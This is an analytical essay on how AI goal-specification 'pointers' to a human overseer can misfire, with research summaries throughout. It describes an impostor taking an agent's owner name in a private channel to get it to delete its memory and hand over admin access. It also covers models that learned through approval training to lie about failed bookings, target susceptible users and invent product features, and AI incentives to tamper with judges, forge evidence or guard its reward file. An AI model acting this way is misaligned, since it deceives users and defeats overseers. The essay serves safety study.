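The designers could also change the formula to accept only answers signed with Alice's secret key. That would exclude the colleague at lunch, but the formula would then point to whoever had the key. Leake and Persson considered tying the files more tightly to the AI by locating its running code or its chosen action, but they weren't sure this would help with the failures that concerned them. It wouldn't help against the colleague, because Alice's computer has the same connection to the AI no matter who is typing.

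### Six agents and their owners

Nobody has a working version of PreDCA or QACI, so there is no record of either one identifying someone nearby instead of the intended person. The closest evidence comes from ordinary AI agents. In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues deployed six, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using them and trying to make them fail. The agents were language models with their own email accounts, file storage and access to a shared chat server. Each agent's owner was the person who had set it up and kept administrative control.

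These agents relied on instruction files, names and conversations to tell who their owner was, not on a formal pointer, so the study can't show how a formula would behave. It does show what can happen when an AI meant to serve one person deals with many.

The agents carried out most requests from people who weren't their owners, and refused mainly when something looked openly suspicious. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email containing it. A third case did more damage to the owner. To protect a non-owner's secret, an agent wiped its own email setup, but the message with the secret was still in the mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand.

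In most of these cases, the agents had enough information to know that they were dealing with someone other than their owner, and they complied anyway. They seem to have lacked a firm rule about whose interests came first. An owner who stepped in could still prevail, though. One agent spent over an hour promising an angry researcher that it would leave the server, but agreed to stay as soon as its owner objected.

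Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and didn't estimate how often such failures occur. They also let untrusted people contact agents directly, which the security advice for their software warns against. A more secure system might have done much better.

In one case, an agent mistook a researcher for its owner. The researcher first took the owner's display name in a channel where the agent had already dealt with the researcher's account. The agent noticed that the account hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then tried the same name in a new private channel, where the agent had no earlier conversation to check against, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its own memory and configuration files on the researcher's instructions and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

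A test of causal closeness would have done no better inside that private channel, because the impostor saw everything the agent wrote and could answer at once, while the owner saw nothing. But a pointer fixed during the agent's first moments would probably have identified the owner, since the impostor appeared only after the agent had been running for days.

During setup, the researchers told Jarvis, another of the six agents, that its owner was Daniel Varga, a freelance graphic designer in Texas with an AI-generated life story. A pointer based on that description would presumably have matched nobody, while one based on early closeness would have identified the researcher who typed the introduction.

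## When the pointer lands on a corrupted or coerced person

Suppose the pointer correctly picks out Alice rather than a copy, a colleague or an older model. She may still be feverish, frightened or misinformed when the AI consults her, or someone may have changed what she cares about. The AI would then follow an answer that came from Alice but she would have rejected a month earlier.

### Four ways to get a "yes"

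Suppose the AI asks Alice for permission to control her bank account. In her normal state she would say no, but several things could change her answer.

| | What happened | What would bring back the "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Someone told her that thieves will empty the account tonight unless the AI takes over. | The truth |
| Impairment | She has a high fever and hasn't slept for two days. | Rest and medicine |
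| Threat or bribe | A man will hurt her brother if she refuses, or pay her if she agrees. | Removing the threat or the payment |
| Altered values | After a drug or months of pressure, she no longer cares about running her own life. | Undoing the change itself |

A lie, a fever or a threat can leave Alice's values as they were, so an AI that knew her well enough could work out what she would have said without it. If her values have changed, the correction is harder, because she now says yes sincerely and keeps saying it when she is rested, informed and safe. Real cases can involve both, as when someone cuts her off from her friends, beginning with lies and eventually changing what she wants.

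It also matters who corrupted Alice. An AI that is pursuing her approval has a reason to corrupt her. A thief or an abusive partner has other reasons, and may have started years before anyone built the AI. A safeguard against corruption by the AI may therefore not protect her from corruption by other people, or vice versa.

### Approval afterwards or beforehand

Suppose the AI can either help Alice honestly or tamper with her by changing her beliefs, values or answers to make its goal easier to satisfy. The ratings here are invented.

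| | Rating from Alice afterwards | Rating from Alice as she was before the AI acted |
|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tampering | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Tampering beats honest help by 1.0 to 0.7 if the goal is Alice's approval afterwards, but honest help wins by 0.6 to 0.1 if the goal is the approval of the earlier Alice. Under the goal of later approval, even unreliable tampering can win. If it works with probability p and scores 0 when it fails, its expected score is higher than that of honest help whenever p is above 0.7.

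*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example in which an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the AI's first push at −100, but once he has changed he rates each further push at +100. If the AI adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two pushes and positive from the third. Its best policy is therefore to convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead.

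The obvious remedy is to use the judgment of the person's earlier self. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) first scores a possible future using ratings from models of people as they would be in that future. He then points out that the AI could raise this score by altering people, so his corrected version takes the ratings from people as they are when the AI starts. Altering people later doesn't change who they were at the start, so it no longer raises the score directly.

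The earlier Alice then has to rate a future she has never seen. Hibbard's AI runs its model of the world once up to the present and once up to the future being rated. The present-day Alice in the model explores an interactive simulation of that future until she gives it a value between 0 and 1. But the AI controls what the simulation shows her, which could make deception possible again. For example, she might rate the future much higher if she never met the tampered Alice in it.

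The person's earlier self may also have bad values. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, an AI that serves his initial values will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Their other example, adapted from Parfit, is Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. An AI that serves Derek's initial values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate it. So a pointer to the earlier self removes the AI's direct reward for changing the person, but the AI may still change them as a side effect of giving them what they used to want.

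Hibbard doesn't want to freeze values forever either, which he compares to running today's world on the prejudices of past centuries. He would design the AI to relearn people's values periodically, whether or not doing so serves its current goal. However, Carroll and colleagues note that relearning may not end a lock-in, because if the AI has kept Bob in his old state, he will ask to stay there. Each update also uses ratings from Alice after she has been living with the AI since the last one.

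How soon an update is needed depends on how quickly people change. For *PRISM-X* (2026), researchers showed 530 people what they had written roughly 22 months earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. This is encouraging for a pointer to Alice as she was a year or two ago. However, people may agree with their own words just to be consistent, and views on how a chatbot should behave are only a small part of what someone values.

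### What Kosoy's rule protects

PreDCA also picks out the earlier Alice, but by a different method. Kosoy claims that if the AI modifies people, only their earlier, unmodified selves count as precursors, so the modification causes no problem.

If the AI rewires Alice's brain, the rewired Alice exists only because of what the AI did. She therefore couldn't have prevented the AI from running, so she fails the precursor test, just as a newly created person would. The AI takes its goal from the program that was running before, whatever the rewired Alice wants.

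Pointing the AI to the person who could have stopped it removes its reward for tampering but doesn't undo harm that other people did to that person earlier. Suppose a cult spent ten years changing Alice's values before she helped build the AI. By the time she could have stopped the AI, she already had the cult's values, so the AI pursues the cult's aims. The designers could point to Alice at an earlier date, but they would have to know that something had gone wrong and when.

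Earlier threats may do less damage under this rule than under one that copies her behavior. If she signed a document because she believed her brother was in danger, an AI that infers her goal and beliefs from her whole policy could conclude that she cares about her brother and wouldn't have signed otherwise. The brain-record scheme could go wrong if the technicians recorded her during the threat, because a simulation that continues from that recording starts out frightened and might shape its answers to please the man who threatened her.

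False evidence about the earlier Alice is a separate problem, because someone can forge it without any contact with her. The AI can't observe the past directly, so it relies on diaries, messages and recordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a 90% probability that Alice opposed a plan, or odds of 9 to 1. Someone then plants a forged diary entry, which the AI takes for genuine and considers 30 times as likely if she favored the plan as if she opposed it. The odds that she opposed it fall to 9 to 30, a probability of about 23%.

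The AI itself has a reason to forge the diary if its goal refers to "whatever the diary shows", but not if the goal refers to what Alice actually valued, because the forgery wouldn't change that. Hibbard uses a related idea to prevent misreporting in the learning stage. One agent only watches people and reports a model of the world, and its score depends on how well the model fits events that have already happened. Hibbard proves that the agent can't raise this score by misreporting.

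The later Alice might notice the mistake and complain. But Kosoy lists limited deference as a weakness of PreDCA. Once the AI is confident that it has found the right people, it defers to them only as far as its inferred goal requires, so her complaint counts mainly as evidence about what she used to want.

### A threat inside QACI's interval

QACI also starts from a time before the AI runs, but its answers come from counterfactual days on which other people can still act. The real question Alice receives is only random text, so nobody gains much by threatening her over it. The counterfactual question may ask how to score a powerful AI's actions, and a man who reads it over her shoulder would learn how valuable her answer is. He could then threaten her brother to make her sign a scoring function that he dictates.

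Nothing in the definition by Leake and Persson appears to exclude this answer, because a file signed under threat is still correctly signed.

The preference for early files could let a rare threat determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man appears in only 5% of the ways the altered day could go, but a frightened Alice signs after two hours instead of twenty. If the files are otherwise equally easy to find, each file signed under threat gets about 10², or 100, times the weight of a free one. The dictated answers then have a total weight of 5 × 100 = 500 against 95 for the free ones, or about 84% of the total.

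A threat can also begin before the interval. Like the locked door, it then carries over into every counterfactual version of the day.

Leake and Persson's tentative bargaining rule applies too late to help. The AI uses it only when combining the scoring functions, and by then it has already mistaken the man's scoring function for Alice's.

Alice could partly defend herself. An answer in QACI can include further questions, which return the whole range of possible replies instead of only the most likely one. She could therefore write her first answer so that it discards any later reply lacking a phrase she includes only when she is free. But whoever dictates the first answer can leave that check out. To protect the first answer, the designers would have to put the check in the formula itself, and even then the man could force her to reveal the phrase. A shorter interval would give him less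 time, but it would also give Alice less time to think.

### Scoring a tampered judgment near zero

Christiano later proposed a different way to use Alice's judgment. The AI's goal would depend on what people actually conclude in the real world, after as much time as they need, rather than on a simulated person's verdict, as in his 2012 proposal. He hoped to avoid defining the goal by what people would have said in other circumstances. But because the AI would share a world with the people who judge it, the goal would have to penalize interfering with them.

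Christiano's answer is to ask for many small judgments along the way. After each short period, such as an hour, the question for Alice is how much of her value was lost when she became the person she now is. The answer runs from 0% to 100%, and in ordinary hours it should be tiny. Once she is wise enough to understand the AI's actions fully, she gives a final score between 0 and 1. The utility is the product

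U = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ × F,

where rᵢ is the fraction of her value that survived period i and F is the final score.

Suppose there are ten periods, and Alice keeps 99% of her value in an ordinary one. Honest help earns F = 0.7, so U = 0.99¹⁰ × 0.7 ≈ 0.63. Tampering earns F = 1.0, but only 1% of her value is judged to survive the period when it happens. The enthusiastic tampered judgment therefore counts for almost nothing, with U = 0.99⁹ × 0.01 × 1.0 ≈ 0.009. Adding the scores wouldn't work as well, because many good periods could make up for the one in which a robot accomplice replaced her.

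The product penalizes any loss, no matter who caused it. An AI with this goal therefore has a reason to protect Alice from cults and blackmailers as well as to leave her alone. A pointer to her past doesn't automatically give it that reason.

This depends on the local judgment detecting the tampering. If the AI changes Alice so subtly that the period still gets 99%, tampering earns 0.99¹⁰ × 1.0 ≈ 0.90 and beats honest help again. Christiano says that whoever makes the local judgments has to understand everything relevant that the AI understands. For example, if the AI knows that a certain sequence of news stories will make Alice more obedient, the judge has to know it too. A commenter worried that small hidden changes might build up over many periods.

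Christiano hoped that AIs trained to answer questions honestly would give the judge this understanding, which he considered the hard part of the safety problem. The judge would at least have an easier task than working out what Alice values, since it would only have to recognize that someone had interfered with her thinking. He also expected many problems with multiplying the scores in this way.

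### Models trained to win approval

No one has trained an AI on any of these formulas. But many experiments have trained language models on people's reactions to the models' replies, which amounts to a crude pointer to later approval.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence among therapy clients who wanted support for such behavior. When only 2% of the clients rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognize those clients from their background descriptions and behaved well with the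 rest.

Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the first model stopped lying about success and instead began to talk users out of the trip. Adding safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

The timing of the rating makes a large difference. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants with simulated customers who could see prices but not the products' features. When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their purchases fell below zero, because the assistants had learned to claim features the products lacked. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating the conversation, satisfaction and real value rose together.

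A later judge has the benefit of hindsight, which helps against deception but not against altered values. If the assistant lied about a television having an 8K screen, the customer can find out once it arrives. But a customer whom the assistant had taught not to care about the screen would be happy with or without 8K.

A second study, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured the false claims. When a model had information that a product lacked the desired feature, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8% of cases before training for satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that its claims had stopped tracking the facts, not that it had become confused about them.

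Competition has a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more, even though they had instructed the models to stay truthful. According to *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), making nearly 40% of simulated users biased was enough to make one small model substantially less honest.

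In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (November 2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained models with simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by people whom other readers had judged to be at fault. The original model told about 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of such users, and hardly changed when training included none.

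Some of the test messages asked the model to say directly if the writer was wrong. This gave almost no protection, since the rise was 11 points for those writers and 13 for people who made no request. The models could still tell who was at fault as well as before, but they had become more willing to reassure everyone. In effect, the later approval of other people outweighed the writer's explicit request for honesty.

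Zhang and colleagues explain why their results differed from those of Williams and colleagues, whose models singled out susceptible users. Zhang and colleagues' model did the same when training revealed what each user wanted. It reassured validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with everyone else than it had been before training. So an AI that knows Alice well could target her for tampering, while one that can't identify her weaknesses may flatter everyone.

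All these experiments used simulated users in training, mostly with small models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real products mislead people. Evidence from real people supports one step in the argument, which is that people often approve of replies that may mislead them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the flattering model more.

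*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and showed signs of regret, for instance after sending a message it had written. Approval therefore dropped when people noticed that something had gone wrong, and a deceived Alice doesn't notice.

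### When is a change of mind legitimate?

Every remedy so far has to distinguish corrupting Alice from helping her think. A standard that is too strict prevents her from ever learning anything from the AI, while one that is too loose lets the AI talk her into whatever suits it.

One proposal is to look for concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. That covers the assistant that lied about bookings, but not open threats or influence that nobody intended. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or advocate any values. Others read a fixed text of AI-generated considerations. Those who chatted put 0.37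 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than those who read the text, but the difference had almost vanished by the next task.

Nobody in that study had a hidden aim, and a small shift that fades within one task hardly seems like corruption. But a formula that measured Alice's values in the minutes after such a chat would preserve the shift permanently.

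*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates harm in the process of influence from harm in its outcome. The researchers measure the first by counting manipulative cues and the second by measuring changes in participants. Either harm can occur without the other, since a guilt trip can fail and a fair argument can lead someone to a bad decision. The process seems more important for a judge like Alice, because calling an outcome bad already assumes the values that the AI is supposed to learn from her.

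Sharma and colleagues instead ask whether a person's judgments are authentic, meaning true to the deeper principles that guide that person across situations. They accept that people may knowingly defer to someone else. This standard matches the ordinary idea of being oneself, but it is hard to test from outside, and some people's deeper principles change for good reasons.

The designers could compare Alice with the person she would have become if the AI had done nothing. This baseline looks more objective, but Carroll and colleagues object that using it means giving up on the AI helping her improve beyond that. Alice might also have met the cult without the AI. Carroll and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of the person that could result would rate its policy at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, this rule permits only inaction.

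Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics alone may not be able to settle the matter. Bob's ratings would look the same if the AI were coaxing him into regular exercise, which he dreads now and would insist on later. Many people who object to the conversion would approve of the exercise. A formula that contains only the ratings can't distinguish the two cases, so the designers have to judge which influences are acceptable.

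Data on real changes in people's preferences also leave the cause unclear. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people had daily conversations with an AI for a month. Among those who talked about personal matters, the share who preferred to confide in a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, compared with a fall from 83.1% to 81.6% among those who kept to other subjects. The first group may have learned that an AI can be a good listener, or they may have become dependent on it, and the percentages fit both explanations.

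Alice's acceptance test rejects anything the AI selected for its effect on her answer. A good teacher also selects examples for their effect, but would give the same lesson even if it led the student to disagree. This suggests checking whether the AI would still have shown Alice a given report if the report had made her less favorable to the AI's plans. If not, her change of mind shouldn't count, even if everything in the report was true.

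## When the pointer lands on a larger system

A pointer can pick out Alice, well rested and under no pressure, and still include too much besides her. Her answers depend on her notes, her colleagues, the news she read that morning and, further back, the whole history of the universe. A formula that identifies "whatever produced this recording" needs a rule for how many of these causes to include, and a simplicity prior is a bad rule for this.

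### The universe as the shortest program

Christiano described the problem in December 2011, four months before he published the brain-record scheme. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behavior is essentially that description, so the designers would learn nothing about the person alone.

Compare two programs that reproduce an hour of Alice's brain data (the numbers are invented):

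- **A free-standing model of her brain** lists the connections between her neurons and their strengths. It takes 3 trillion bits.
- **A universe program** contains the laws of physics and the starting conditions, which take 500 bits. It runs them for billions of years and then reads off the data at an address, which takes 200 bits. The total is 700 bits.

The universe program also produces every connection in Alice's brain, but as a by-product of simulating the physics. The prior doesn't depend on running time, so the brain model gets almost no weight.

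The address can take many bits to specify. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) gives the example of a tiny program that writes the numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on into one endless string. That string contains every finite sequence of bits, including Alice's recording, but saying where the recording starts would take about as many bits as the recording itself.

In an orderly universe, addresses are much shorter. Hutter estimates that 75 bits pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 more pick out the Earth among the planets, and 33 pick out one person among 7 billion. Choosing one hour from an eighty-year life would add about 20. The total is about 131 bits, which leaves about 69 of the 200 for instructions on how to turn particles into a brain recording.

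The invented figure of 500 bits for the laws is probably too low. Hutter guesses that a program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or perhaps a tenth of that, which is 16,000 to 160,000 bits. The higher figure hardly helps the brain model. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, expects a randomly assembled human mind-state to need something like petabytes, and a petabyte is 8,000 trillion bits. The mind-state of someone who existed has a far shorter description, because a program can generate the universe and extract that person from it.

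Leuenberger assumes determinism for simplicity. If some events are random, then according to *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, a program for the universe's history has to contain the laws "plus the information about the historical noise". The accidents that shaped Alice's genes and memories might add a trillion bits to the universe program, or ten trillion. The brain model also has to include the results of those accidents wherever they show in her behavior, so it isn't clear that randomness gives it an advantage in length, and nobody has measured the length of either program.

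### Where does the question go?

The universe program becomes a problem when the AI has a new question for Alice, though it may seem harmless because it contains a perfectly good version of her.

A brain model takes inputs, but the universe program can ignore the recorded inputs and still produce the right outputs, because its simulated history already contains the room, the scanner and everything Alice saw. If the AI then gives it a new question, it ignores that too and returns whatever Alice did during the original hour.

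A version that responds to questions needs extra instructions for where to insert the questions and how to turn them into something Alice can perceive. If these instructions take 150 bits (another invented number), the responsive version has 2^−150 times the weight of the version that ignores its input. Under the brain-record rule, "Alice" would then answer no new questions. This is an inference from the written rule.

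The designers could try to prevent it by showing Alice 1,000 random bits during the recording and having her read them aloud. A program that ignores its input would have to store all 1,000 bits, while the responsive version would need only the 150-bit slot to read them from its input. But this works only if the bits are truly random. In a deterministic universe, the laws and starting conditions already fix them, so the program that ignores its input needs no extra bits to produce them.

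Even a program with a slot might have it in the wrong place. Say the AI asks whether it should take over the power grid. The program could insert the question at any of these points:

- **Alice's optic nerve.** She sees words that nobody else can see. She asks the technician about them, he tells her the screen is blank, and her answer is a request for a doctor.
- **The screen.** The technician reads the question too, and calls his manager before Alice has finished thinking.
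- **The designers' plans.** They decided weeks ago to ask about the power grid. The program now has to change the past so that they made this decision, and designers who would ask such a question might also have hired someone other than Alice.

Each choice changes one thing, holds a different set of things fixed, and may produce a different answer. The simplicity prior favors whichever slot is easiest to describe, which may not be the one that gives Alice a fair chance to think.

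QACI uses Christiano's hazard as its method, since its pair of programs starts from a complete universe and specifies what to replace and what to leave alone. But the scheme doesn't specify which parts of that universe may influence the answer, and the longer Alice takes, the more of the world influences what she writes.

### Notebooks and advisers

Even without a universe program, it isn't obvious where Alice ends. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person's mind can include things outside the body. In its main example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook does for him what memory does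 for her. He always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what is written in it. They add that a secretary or an accountant might play a similar part in someone's beliefs.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that this confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one. A mathematician needs a pencil to multiply large numbers, but the pencil doesn't think. On their view, Otto remembers only that he has a notebook, which contains an address.

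The dispute changes what counts as tampering with Alice. If her notes are part of her, rewriting them alters the judge herself, and otherwise it gives the same judge false evidence. Her answer would be wrong either way, so the designers can avoid the question by protecting the notes. The narrower boundary is better for picking out the beneficiary, because an AI could keep Alice's laptop in perfect order without helping her.

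A boundary around her brain alone can also leave out too much. A participant in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* points out that desires operate through the environment. If the first human a superintelligence encountered was having pleasure artificially stimulated, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If the first humans it encountered were living as their distant ancestors did, it might conclude that humans value nutritious food or healthy babies, even though the brains would be basically the same in both cases.

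Advisers are a harder case than notebooks because they have their own aims. An answer that Alice reaches with their help stops being hers when she can no longer overrule them.

### Companies and governments

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organizations are agents in their own right. Their argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose Alice and two colleagues run a company that approves a project only if it is both safe and affordable.

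| | Safe? | Affordable? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments aren't. If the company wants a consistent position, it can vote on the two conditions and accept what follows. It then approves the project, although two of its three directors oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that a group's view on a question can differ from what most of its members think, and that a group able to keep its views consistent in this way can count as an agent.

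An individualist can reply that the three people's votes and the company's rule explain everything here, so we don't need to count the company as a further agent. List and Pettit agree that the members' attitudes determine the result, but they argue that one can't infer the company's view from the members' views on the project alone.

A pointer can land on a company even if the company has no mind. Suppose Alice, the company's spokesperson, types "We approve" when she herself would say no. In one valid sense, the source of that text is the company. An AI that treats the company as its judge will follow the company's voting rule, and one that treats it as its beneficiary may pursue the company's growth at Alice's expense.

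Large organizations may take fewer bits to point to than people. There are about 200 national governments, so an index of them needs only 8 bits, compared with Hutter's 33 for a person. If Alice speaks for a government and the recording covers only her official statements, she and the government may fit it equally well. The 25-bit difference would then give the government about 33 million times her weight. But this count leaves out the bits needed to specify where a government's decisions appear, which could cancel the advantage.

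The AI can distinguish Alice's personal answers from official statements by asking what the output would have been if she had privately held the opposite opinion while everyone else's instructions stayed the same. Only a personal answer would change. Recording her at home, on subjects her employer has no position on, would also help.

### Formal definitions of an agent

A formula can't rely on the intuition that Alice and her company are separate things. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers what it describes as the first formal causal definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

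They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. A mouse that learns about the change will start going left, and this adaptation makes it an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

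Alice passes this test easily. But so does a company that would set a different price if its customers cared more about price, which is one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, and so does Alice together with her notebook. Designers can use the definition to establish that something is an agent, but not to choose between two agents when one contains the other.

A formal test for agency sometimes picks out a larger system than the intended person. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat carries on as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. By the same reasoning, if Alice's employer has drilled her to give a fixed reply, the reply alone fails the test, but the employer and the training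 together may pass.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) observe in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the method gives only a yes or no and requires someone to sort the variables into two types by hand. They propose a graded measure instead. The score is how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence. For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the average log-probability of a correct prediction rises from −0.69 to −0.50, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

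Such scores could lead to the wrong choice if a pointer selects the most goal-directed system it can find. MacDermott and colleagues note that larger decision problems allow higher scores because they offer more evidence of a goal. Suppose Alice makes 10 yes-or-no decisions, always serves her goal, and scores 6.9. Her company makes 1,000 such decisions and serves its goal only 80% of the time, but scores about 190. The pointer would select the company because it makes more decisions, even though it serves its goal less reliably. Dividing each score by the number of decisions would correct this example, but the formula would then need a rule for what counts as one decision.

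#### Is there a boundary to find?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measure is objective, and that it shows only how well a formal model fits the system someone is using the model to describe.

They argue in part that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs toward the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or just an end to its hunger, and its behavior in the maze fits all three. If a black hole replaces the cheese, every move leads to the same end, and whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeler sets up the problem.

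They also consider a case with two mice. The usual diagrams assume one agent in an environment that doesn't react strategically. When each mouse's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, the diagram contains a loop. Methods from game theory can handle loops, but they become exponentially harder to use as the number of possible decisions grows. Alice and her advisers also make choices based on what they expect from each other, so the same objection applies to the boundary a pointer would need to draw between them.

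In a small experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained as many as 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may have been inadequate, so the result is weak evidence that goals can't be read from a network's weights.

If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, designers can't write "the agent at this keyboard" and expect the world to determine that agent's boundaries. A pointer is still possible, because a formula that fixes one modeling framework returns a definite answer. But the designers would have to choose the framework, much as they choose a date for Alice's values, and they would have no guarantee that the answer was Alice. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers are open about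 the assumptions.

Kosoy's test of causal closeness partly solves the problem. A company that has to hold a meeting can't reply to the AI within five seconds, so requiring replies that fast excludes it. But the test can't separate Alice from the laptop she types on.

### Only a part of Alice

Preferring the smallest system that fits is an obvious way to keep a pointer from selecting something larger than Alice, but it can select only a part of her instead. For example, the region of her brain that controls her fingers is also a source of everything she types. That region would be useless as a judge because it depends on the rest of her brain for its instructions.

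A habit can cause the same error. Suppose Alice has clicked "Accept" on 200 software notices without reading them. A program that always outputs "yes" reproduces this record and is perhaps 20 bits long (an invented number), so the simplicity prior gives it more weight than any model of her judgment. The program would also output "yes" to the question of whether the AI may take over her bank account.

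A few refusals wouldn't correct this. If she had declined 20 of the 200 notices, the program could list the exceptions in about 90 bits. Its total of 110 bits would still be below the 700 for the universe program, and trillions below the brain model. With a long and varied recording, the list of exceptions grows until the universe program becomes shorter. The pointer then selects the universe instead of a habit, and the free-standing model of Alice is never the shortest program in this example.

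## When the pointer lands on the AI itself

A pointer that picks out Alice's habit of clicking "Accept" at least picks out something about Alice. A pointer can instead pick out the AI that is evaluating it, and then nobody's judgment constrains what the AI does.

Suppose the goal is to take the action a with the highest rating r(a), where r comes from whoever the pointer identifies. If that is Alice, r is fixed before the AI chooses, and some actions rate higher than others. If it is the technician, r is the wrong function but still rules out some bad actions, since the technician presumably doesn't want the power grid to fail either. But if it is the AI itself, the AI can choose any action a and set r(a) = 1. The goal is then circular, because any action the AI takes can satisfy it.

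Such an AI would still have a reason to stop anyone from erasing the rating, and might go to great lengths to protect the file that stores it. Its other actions would depend on arbitrary details of its design, such as which of several equally rated options it considers first.

The pointer can identify the AI instead of Alice in three ways. The AI can write the answer that the pointer reads, Alice can let an AI answer for her, or the AI can influence a hypothetical Alice because she reasons about what it will do.

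### The AI writes the answer

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies a closely related incentive in agents that learn their values over time. Such an agent may prefer to learn values that are easy to satisfy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice is equally likely to choose an easy goal, on which the AI would score 0.9, or a demanding one, on which it would score 0.5. Its expected score is 0.7 if it waits for her answer, but 0.9 if it writes "the easy one" itself and the pointer accepts this.

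Armstrong works out when agents of certain types have this incentive, and describes an "indifferent" agent that doesn't have it. In the example, the AI would be indifferent if the designers added 0.4 to its score whenever Alice chose the demanding goal, because it would then expect a score of 0.9 whichever goal she chose. This removes the motive to forge her answer, but the AI still needs a rule for telling her answer from other text.

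QACI tries to supply that rule. QACI's signature doesn't help here, because the AI can sign a file as easily as anyone else. Leake's worry about AIs that fill the future with signed answers applies to the designers' own AI as well as other people's.

The main defense is to require the user's answer to come before the AI. Leake took from PreDCA the idea of relying on a past version of the user, and proposed locating a file that identifies the AI and requiring that file to come causally after Alice's answer. The formula that Leake and Persson published places only the question before μ₂, the data that the designers collect before launch, and searches for the answer anywhere in the future of the altered question.

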